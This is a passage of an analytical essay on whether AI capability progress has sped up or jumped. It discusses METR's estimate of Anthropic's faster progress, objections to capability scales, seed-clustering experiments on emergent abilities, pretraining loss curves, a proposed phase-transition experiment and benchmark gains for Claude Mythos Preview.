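On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence of a more recent slope change. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

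Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

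Catching up with competitors may also explain part of the speed-up. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, which is close to METR's ratio. But Anthropic's best model was 3.1 points behind GPT-5 at the start of the faster period, and Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of its closest competitor at the end. About a quarter of Anthropic's gain in that period was therefore a one-time gain from overtaking competitors.

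The two versions of the index may also weight abilities differently. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics among the strongest models. Anthropic has used its version to calculate a slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview, so the choice of index matters for that model.

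The total gain over one year cannot show whether the trend became faster or jumped once. Over that year, progress at 1.9 times the old rate produces the same gain as a single jump worth 0.9 years of progress followed by a return to the old rate. Distinguishing the two requires knowing when the gains occurred within the year, but one developer releases only a few leading models a year.

The cause of the speed-up is also hard to check. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating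 AI research right now* (2026) points out that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

Cotra argues that the effect could compound, because better models would speed up the research that produces their successors. If so, smooth acceleration would be the best of the four hypotheses, and scores could rise extremely fast without any model crossing a critical point.

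### Why the measurements are getting worse

In March 2026, Cotra gave two reasons for the wide interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6, besides the near-saturation of METR's original tasks. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those would take people instead of timing people doing them.

The title of METR's second November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), could describe either a jump or a faster trend. The report presents tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The time horizon kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff considered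 none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

People have to mark the answers to open-ended tasks, and they may disagree. If each new set of tasks includes more open-ended ones, this can also lower the measured rate of progress, even though models are improving as fast as before at everything the old set covered.

The slope of the time-horizon trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing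 its slope. The slope would change if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

### Lewis's objection to the scale

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a unit that means the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. We need such a unit to say that one gain is larger than another, or that progress is accelerating. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but the distance between the scores depends on the design of the scale.

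The ECI's distances come from the logistic curve. If a benchmark has a discrimination of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. With a straight line, the second rise would be only about 1.7 times the first. Lewis notes that a clipped straight line fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve, with R² values of 0.868 and 0.864. He considers this particular problem fairly minor because changing the curve would alter small gaps between models but leave the broad picture much the same.

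The choice of scale matters far more for time horizons. METR's estimate is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, the step between them is larger than all progress up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the step is 1.3, compared with 8.2 to get from one minute to 293. Lewis finds the description in minutes implausible. He also shows that the logarithm of the time horizon follows the plain percentage of tasks solved quite closely, with each doubling corresponding to about six percentage points. The linear trend in the ECI and the exponential trend in time horizons therefore show much the same progress on different scales.

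Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in task length don't add equal difficulty. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

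A model series with steadily rising ability would pass through the flat region quickly, which would look like a burst of progress on METR's chart. But the flat region can't explain the pace since early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of 59 minutes that February, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, a doubling roughly every three months. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, gives a doubling time of less than five months, compared with the original seven months.

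### A shared artefact in 2024?

Lewis also suggests that a change in benchmarks could explain the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In Epoch AI's fit, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, so the same improvement in a model changes their scores more. If the item response model does not fully correct for this, steady progress would seem to speed up when the tests changed.

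The time horizon may have a similar fault. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest have many steps. Because errors compound over many steps, scores should rise faster once models have mastered the single actions and moved on to the longer tasks. The trend does bend when models solve about a quarter of the tasks. If so, the ECI and the time horizon don't independently confirm an acceleration, because both switched to more sensitive tests at about the same point. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with lower discrimination and has no such switch.

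Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be more discriminating, and the ECI may correct for this properly. He did not refit the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks, which would be a more direct test.

Results on ARC-AGI-1 are evidence that the jump was not purely an artefact of changing tests. Reasoning models as a group scored far higher than GPT-4o on the same puzzles, which were created long before anyone could have designed them to suit reasoning models. One benchmark can't show how general the gain was.

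### What survives a change of scale

Rescaling the scores without changing the order of the models doesn't change how long one group took to catch up with another. On the ECI, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the first model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning group to match it was GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. The scores are close enough that measurement error could change that lead. The nine-month figure is less secure because it comes from extending a straight line, and a line that is straight on one scale may be curved on another.

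The ratio of two rates of progress stays the same on a new scale only where both groups pass through the same scores. If g converts the old scale to the new one, the rate on the new scale is g′(y) × dy/dt. Two groups at the same score y have the same factor g′(y), which cancels when we divide one rate by the other. But the leading non-reasoning models stopped at 137.6 and the leading reasoning models started at 136.6, so the two groups overlap by only one point. The reasoning models' 14 points a year and the non-reasoning models' 6 were therefore measured almost entirely on different parts of the scale, and points above 138 may be easier to gain than points below it.

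The same objection applies to METR's ratio of 1.9, which compares Anthropic's older models with newer, higher-scoring ones. Lewis's argument therefore weakens the case for a slope change much more than the case for a jump in late 2024. It also leaves the comparisons between paired models with and without reasoning largely unaffected, because no rescaling would change which model in a pair scores higher, and the two models were released close together.

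Lewis accepts that people can sometimes rank the gaps between performance levels as well as the levels themselves, so rough statements such as "o1 improved on its predecessor far more than GPT-5 Pro did" may still be sensible. For policy questions, he prefers measures that are meaningful in themselves, such as the number of security incidents or the effect on employment.

### When developers release their models

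Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by a steady 14 points a year. If the company releases a model every two months, each scores about 2.3 points higher than the last. If it then waits eight months, the next release gains about 9.3 points, four times the usual step, although the pace of progress has not changed.

The simplest correction is to subtract what the trend would have added between the two releases. OpenAI's o1-mini came out 84 days after the previous record-holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older line has a slope of 6.4 points a year before rounding, which would have raised the record by 1.5 points over those 84 days. Release timing therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the 6.6-point jump.

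More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. A chart that carries the latest record forward until the next release lags behind the models still in development. If progress is a steady 14 points a year, the average lag is 7 points with yearly releases and 0.6 points with monthly ones. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the average public record by more than 6 points relative to the developer's real progress, which could wrongly appear as a level shift in a fitted curve. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its April analysis with straight lines between consecutive records and reached the same broad conclusions.

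The measured growth rate also depends on where the period ends. Over the ten months from October 2025 to mid-August 2026, the ECI record rose at about 14 points a year, the same as the long-run trend. Between GPT-5 Pro in October and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the rate was about 21 points a year, which looks like a clear acceleration. Claude Fable 5 then raised the record slightly in June, and no model had beaten that by mid-August.

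A chart of record scores favours lucky ones. If ten equally able models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will typically be about 2.3 points too high. As more companies release strong models, the record can rise a little for this reason alone. Evaluators can reduce the effect by retesting each new record-holder and by fitting trends to each developer's main models as well as to the records.

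### From a break in the trend to a phase transition

A phase transition in how models generalise would most naturally appear on a time chart as a level shift. Models released before developers crossed the critical value would lack an ability that later ones have. The shift of late 2024 has this shape, but its known cause doesn't require a critical point. Developers began training models to reason at length and gave them more computation to do it. The chart can't show whether performance rose gradually or suddenly as developers increased that training or computation.

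A lasting increase in slope is harder to connect with a phase transition, because a change of state in one network does not make its successors improve faster. Faster research, more reinforcement learning or more investment would explain it more naturally, especially if several developers speed up together.

A steady trend doesn't rule out a phase transition, because an index built from dozens of benchmarks can hide an abrupt change in one ability. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but on the ECI it was only 0.5 points ahead of Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.

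A developer could improve on the comparison between models with and without reasoning by giving copies of one base model increasing amounts of reasoning training, then testing them all on the same tasks with the same token budget. This would track success against the amount of training instead of release date. If success rose at one particular amount, and over a narrower range in larger models, that would be evidence of a phase transition.

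## Varying size, data and random seed one at a time

Two released models usually differ in size, training data, training method and thinking time, so we can't tell from their scores alone which change produced the improvement. If each of these four factors has an old and a new setting, there are 16 combinations, and the public sees only two. Outsiders often don't know the settings either. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, and many used far less.

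Changing one factor at a time from the old model can still miss the cause of a jump. A larger token budget may not help a model with no training in long reasoning, and that training may not help much if the budget is small, but the two together could produce a jump. Finding such an effect requires testing the changes in combination as well as separately.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran small-scale experiments with different pairings of training recipes and public datasets representing the years from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, using several random seeds. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. Comparing only the 2019 pairing with the 2025 one would have shown just the combined gain. The benchmarks were fairly easy and mostly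 multiple choice, so the split may differ for harder tasks.

### One recipe and thousands of networks

A test for a phase transition needs even tighter control. The experimenter has to keep the training recipe fixed, vary one condition in small steps, train many networks with different seeds at each step, and score them on a continuous scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* comes closest, with about 6,000 small transformers trained from scratch.

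In one of its tasks, networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answer backwards, with markers for lining up the digits, because earlier work had found that this helps transformers handle longer sums. The other task was to count from one number to another. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60. Both tests measure generalisation, since no network had seen examples that long.

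The researchers varied the networks' depth (the number of layers) and width (the amount of computation within each layer) separately, so they could tell which mattered. For addition, they trained 200 networks at each of seven widths and eight depths. For counting, they trained 250 networks at each of eight widths and five depths.

### Two clusters of outcomes

The smallest networks all failed to add the longer numbers. Some networks succeeded once they had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, and from that size up, the scores at many sizes formed a high cluster and a low one. The researchers interpret the size at which networks first succeeded as the minimum capacity for the task. One-layer networks of every width failed on the longer counting sequences, although they were almost perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on.

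Above the minimum capacity, the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size, as did their average score. But the most common score stayed low for several sizes and then jumped, because the high-scoring cluster had become larger than the low-scoring one.

A made-up example shows how this affects an ordinary scaling chart, which has one network at each size. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success at five sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises in equal steps of 17 points, from 13.5% to 81.5%. A researcher who trains one network at each size, however, sees only scores of 5% and 90%. In 57% of such series, the score jumps once, from 5% to 90%, at a size determined by chance. In nearly all the others, it goes up and down.

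The counting networks produced both kinds of curve. With the same data and settings, the series with seed 93 stayed low and then jumped, while the series with seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. The curve is smooth when every draw comes from the same gradually improving cluster, and it jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one. The researchers chose these two seeds as the most extreme of 250, so they show how much chance can change the curve but not how often it does.

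Chance can also make an average misleading. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful networks improved with every increase in width, but over part of the range fewer networks succeeded.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy did about as well as guessing or better.

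Guessing on a four-option test would earn 25%, so a model that scores near zero is failing to answer in the required format. The clusters therefore mainly separate the copies that learned the format from those that did not. This difference in ability is abrupt, but much smaller than the disputed jumps in frontier models.

### Coexisting phases or something else

Near a first-order transition, both phases can occur under the same conditions, which would produce two clusters. The scoring rule doesn't explain the clusters here, because they remained when continuous scores were used. They also seem to be specific to the ability tested. The general training losses of the language-model copies formed a single smooth peak, so the failed copies hadn't just trained badly overall.

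The closest resemblance to physics comes from a grammar experiment in the same paper. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "The dog that can't bark can run" becomes "Can the dog that can't bark run?". A network that moves the first auxiliary instead would write "Can't the dog that bark can run?". The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and other sentences favoured one or the other. The test used only sentences on which the rules gave different answers.

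When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero. The two states were therefore more distinct in larger networks, as they are in larger magnets.

However, both states occurred over a wide range of data mixes, which is hard to reconcile with a first-order transition in a settled system. In the general formula for phase transitions, the odds between two states depend exponentially on the size of the system, so a large system should show both only close to the critical point. The grammar networks split into two clusters when 10% of the sentences favoured the correct rule, and also at 90% and 100%. It seems more likely that chance events in training decided which rule each network adopted, and that the network then kept it. A system can get trapped in this way near a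 first-order transition, but also without one.

Stopping every run at the same time could also produce two clusters. All the addition networks trained for at most 30,000 steps. Suppose each network has a constant chance per step of suddenly learning the general method, with an average wait of 30,000 steps. Then 63% of the networks would have learned it after 30,000 steps and 86% after twice as many, so the failed networks might only have needed more training. The researchers trained until performance on the training examples had converged, but in grokking, generalisation can come long after that. Training the failed networks for longer would help distinguish these explanations.

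The addition and counting experiments also can't show whether the change sharpens with size, because size was the condition they varied. The MMLU experiment varied the data at two model sizes, and the larger model needed fewer MMLU questions to reach a given level of performance. Two sizes and a few mixtures are too few to tell whether the range of mixtures that produced both clusters was also narrower for the larger model.

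### Loss as the horizontal axis

Charts of performance against training compute don't separate the effects of model size and length of training, because the same compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted performance against training loss instead. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on the tests, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. Scores on MMLU, C-Eval and school mathematics problems rose above chance only once the loss fell below roughly 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%.

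A loss threshold is a useful way to combine results from models of different sizes, and it could explain some jumps between releases. For example, if the older model's loss is 2.25 and the newer one's is 2.05, only the newer one has passed the threshold. But an experimenter can't set the loss directly, because it results from training. The threshold also applies only to models that share a text dataset and a method of dividing text into tokens. It describes when an ability starts to improve, but doesn't show that the network changed state.

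Loss is also an unreliable guide to performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found that a simple formula based on loss closely fitted only 39% of them. On the other tasks, performance was noisy, fell, changed direction, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Seemingly minor changes to the experiment could also change the trend. If most tasks don't follow the formula, a result that departs from it is weak evidence of a phase transition.

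### The same loss, very different scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to help developers agree on safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's loss curve, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Both curves cover pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to predict text.

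*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Each developer measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the loss figures below can't be compared between companies.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
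| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison comes close to varying only one stage of training, but it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer thinking time that came with it.

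These figures limit how far the loss thresholds of 2024 apply to current models. A threshold in pretraining loss can't explain the jump to o1, since the loss hardly changed. Kaplan concluded that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. He considers it an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and a limit on loss would encourage developers to use smaller pretrained models and rely more on reinforcement learning.

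In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much recent progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. He modelled the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models as a function of pretraining loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading developers' closed models.

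Loss can also change suddenly without a matching break in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's loss figures, which were measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Yet the ECI shows no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesises that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

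The sudden change in OpenAI's loss may have several causes. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the break reflects when OpenAI introduced its improvements and is not evidence for or against a critical point. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the break is partly a measurement artefact. Critics note that recent models train more on code, which would help them on OpenAI's test. In Ivanov's data, measuring loss on code instead of web text made little difference to the main result.

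### Forecasting a jump

If researchers can predict a jump from smaller models, the larger model has followed a pattern already present in the smaller ones. Such predictions are difficult mainly because smaller models often score zero on an ordinary test, even when their true success rate is rising steadily with size.

PassUntil, the method described earlier for measuring very low success rates, comes from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023). It keeps sampling answers from a model until one passes. At a success rate of 0.01%, a single success takes 10,000 attempts on average, and measuring the rate to within 10% takes about a million. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used the method on a series of small models to predict how it would do on programming problems. The prediction was off by 0.05%. But on some other tasks, success rose faster with size than their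 formula allowed, so finer measurement doesn't always turn a jump into a predictable trend.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task. The ability then appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would, and more training data lowered the threshold further. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to zero extra data to estimate where the ability would appear without the extra training. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* points out that this result suggests smaller models may have enough capacity for a task but see too few examples of it in ordinary training.

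A threshold that moves with the amount of data could still be a boundary between two phases. Ordinary learning would also move it, because a model that has been trained on a task needs less general ability to do it. The forecasts therefore help predict a jump but don't identify its cause.

Both methods would be less reliable if runs with different seeds clustered into successes and failures. If 5% of runs succeed at one size, a developer that trains a single model has a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The developer may learn very little about how often other runs succeed by sampling more answers from the failed model. If 60% of runs succeed at the next size, the developer will probably see a jump that its earlier model gave it no reason to expect.

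### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a smooth scaling law could result entirely from abrupt gains. In their model, predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a constant, then the loss that remains after a network has learned n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α, which is the same form as the scaling laws for loss.

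Suppose, for example, that α is 1 and each missing skill adds 1 to the loss on every token that needs it. The second skill then comes up a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

| Skills learned | Average extra loss from missing skills | Fall in the average from learning one more skill | Fall as a share of the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 | 9% |
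| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 | 0.1% |

When the network learns its 101st skill, the extra loss on the tokens that depend on it immediately falls from 1 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.00006, too little to notice on a chart. A benchmark that tested only that skill would show a large jump.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial dataset made up of many separate problems, some much more common than others. The networks learned each problem abruptly, but their average loss fell smoothly. In language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly as the models grew, while the loss on others fell gradually. They suggested that the gradual cases depend on several skills at once. These results are consistent with their model, but don't establish that all of a language model's knowledge comes in separate pieces.

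A smooth average can therefore hide sharp changes in individual skills, and averaging over seeds can hide them too, as it did for the addition networks. A reported jump on one task is compatible with a steady scaling law, but it doesn't mean that the model as a whole changed state.

By the same reasoning, if a new model suddenly improves on dozens of unrelated benchmarks, it is unlikely to have learned a different missing skill for each one by coincidence. A shared cause is more plausible, such as reinforcement learning, a larger token budget or a skill that all the tasks need.

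### The decisive experiment

The best test would use training data per parameter as the control parameter and the number of parameters as the system size. A reasonable design has four sizes (0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 6.4 billion parameters), eight amounts of data per parameter at each size, and 20 random seeds for each combination. The architecture, data mixture and training method stay the same throughout. The eight amounts should be closest together where the ability appears, which a few trial runs can locate.

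Twenty seeds are a compromise. If half of all runs would succeed, the measured share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 seeds and about 6 with 80. With five seeds and a true success rate of 80%, there is a one-in-three chance that all five runs succeed and the low cluster goes unnoticed.

For each network, the researchers should record the log-probability of the right answers, the exact-match score and the general loss, on held-out tasks and altered versions of them. If they know the mechanism behind the ability, they should also measure its strength. They should continue some failed runs for several times the normal length. To test for hysteresis, they should continue training some successful networks on a data mixture in which the task appears less often. The competing explanations predict different results.

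| Explanation | Continuous score across seeds | Effect of increasing network size |
|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | Two clusters near one critical amount of data | Both clusters occur over a narrower range of data |
| Continuous transition | One cluster, with the widest spread near the critical amount | The rise gets steeper, and one rescaling rule brings the curves together |
| Crossover | One cluster that improves gradually | The rise covers about the same range at every size |
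| Chance differences without a transition | Two clusters over a wide range of data | The range doesn't narrow |
| Runs stopped too early | Two clusters that merge when failed runs continue | The pattern depends on the length of training |
| Scoring effect | One cluster that improves steadily while the exact-match score jumps | The jump disappears on the continuous score at every size |

If training takes six operations per parameter per token, and the runs average 20 tokens per parameter, the 640 main runs would take about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, less than 1% of 10²⁶. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $2 an hour, they would take about 580,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.2 million. The largest size accounts for 94% of the cost. Leaving it out would reduce the total to about $73,000, but the three remaining sizes would give much weaker evidence that the change keeps sharpening.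 The longer runs would cost extra.

Models this small can learn arithmetic and grammar, but not most of the abilities in dispute at the frontier. The experiment could therefore show that language models go through phase transitions as they generalise, but not that a particular frontier jump was one. Repeating the 160 runs at 10²⁵ FLOPs each would take 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, which only the largest developers could consider. Researchers could use less compute by starting many runs from one saved copy of a large model and varying the seed and the amount of reinforcement learning, but they would miss any differences that arise earlier in training.

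A developer could publish the most important result without giving away its methods. For each network size, it would divide the amount of data at which 90% of runs succeed by the amount at which 10% do. Ratios of 3.0, 1.7 and 1.3 for networks of relative size 1, 4 and 16 would mean the change sharpens with size, while a ratio that stayed at 3.0 would point to a crossover. Publishing these ratios would not disclose the architecture, the data or the true number of parameters. The developer could also safely release the number of seeds and the spread of their scores.

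OpenAI and Anthropic have already published loss curves in private units, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. According to Faisal, Kaplan also proposed that outside auditors work inside the companies to check measurements on models the public can't use. These auditors could confirm that every run used the same recipe and that the developer had reported all of its seeds.

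## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to partners who would use it to secure important software. Anthropic's accompanying technical report, *System Card* (2026), describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier. Outsiders can't retrain the model at several sizes, but the card contains enough results to apply most of the tests that don't require retraining.

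### How large the gain was

The table converts three of the card's results to log-odds. The last two columns compare Mythos Preview with the best earlier score in the card from any developer.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds | Best earlier score | Gain over that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 4.0 | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) | 0.7 |
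| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.3 | 80.8% (Opus 4.6) | 1.3 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.4 | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) | 0.3 |

The gain on the USAMO is about ten times the gain on OSWorld. A single general improvement would explain this only if USAMO scores were about ten times as sensitive to ability as OSWorld scores. Some difference in sensitivity is likely, since a wide spread of difficulty or a few faulty tasks would limit the gain on OSWorld. But a tenfold difference suggests that the model improved much more at writing proofs than at operating a computer. That counts against a phase transition in some general ability, which should have shown up on both benchmarks.

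A transition confined to mathematical proof would fit the uneven pattern better. However, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, earned 40 of the 42 marks on the same contest, compared with about 41 for Mythos Preview and 18 for Opus 4.6. Most of the 55-percentage-point rise therefore came from Anthropic catching up with a competitor. The software results are more unusual because Mythos Preview was well ahead of every other model. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, it scored 77.8%, while the best earlier score in the card was GPT-5.4's 57.7%.

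The figure of 4.0 is also sensitive to small changes in the score, because log-odds stretch the scale near 100%. If Mythos Preview had lost one more mark, the gain would have been 3.3. Three AI models marked the proofs, two of them Anthropic's own (including Mythos Preview itself), and Anthropic used the lowest of the three scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only outside judge, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions, so favouritism probably doesn't explain much of the result.

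### Scoring rule and test conditions

The software benchmarks count a task as solved only if the result passes all the tests, so compounding errors could exaggerate the gain. Checking this requires continuous scores from several earlier models, and Anthropic's automated research tasks provide some. The figures for the first task below come from a rerun on identical hardware, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

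| Research task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in training a small language model | 16.5× | 30.8× | 60.8× |
| Best score in training a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Error in forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

On the first task, Mythos Preview continued an existing trend. If the record had kept growing at its average pace between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it would have reached about 53× by 7 April. Starting the calculation at Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 gives about 64×. Mythos Preview's actual result of 60.8× lies between these two predictions.

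The other two scores barely moved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then clearly improved with Mythos Preview. Exact-match scoring can't explain that. But two earlier models are too few to show how much the scores vary by chance, and the robot score is a best result, so it is more sensitive to luck.

Test conditions greatly affect results on some tasks. In one, the model has to speed up a piece of code. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard agent software, and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. With experimental software, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster, so changing the software improved the result on this task more than changing the model did.

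The Terminal-Bench results support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic ran both of its models with the same software, and Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% while Mythos Preview scored 82.0%. After Anthropic repaired faulty tasks and extended the time limit to four hours, Mythos Preview rose to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. The gap between those two models grew from about 14 points to about 17, so tight time limits had not created it. Anthropic did not publish a result for Opus 4.6 under the longer limits.

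A change in marking created part of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on at least one benchmark. On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% and Mythos Preview 86.1%. Before these runs, Anthropic had started showing the automatic marker each model's reasoning as well as its answer. It found that this made little difference except on CharXiv, where it noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score.

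Other benchmarks were too easy to measure the gain. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 security challenges from Cybench, and it solved all of them in every attempt. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, most of the improvement was in efficiency. Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, compared with 83.7% for Opus 4.6, but used about a fifth as many tokens.

### Leaked questions and new tasks

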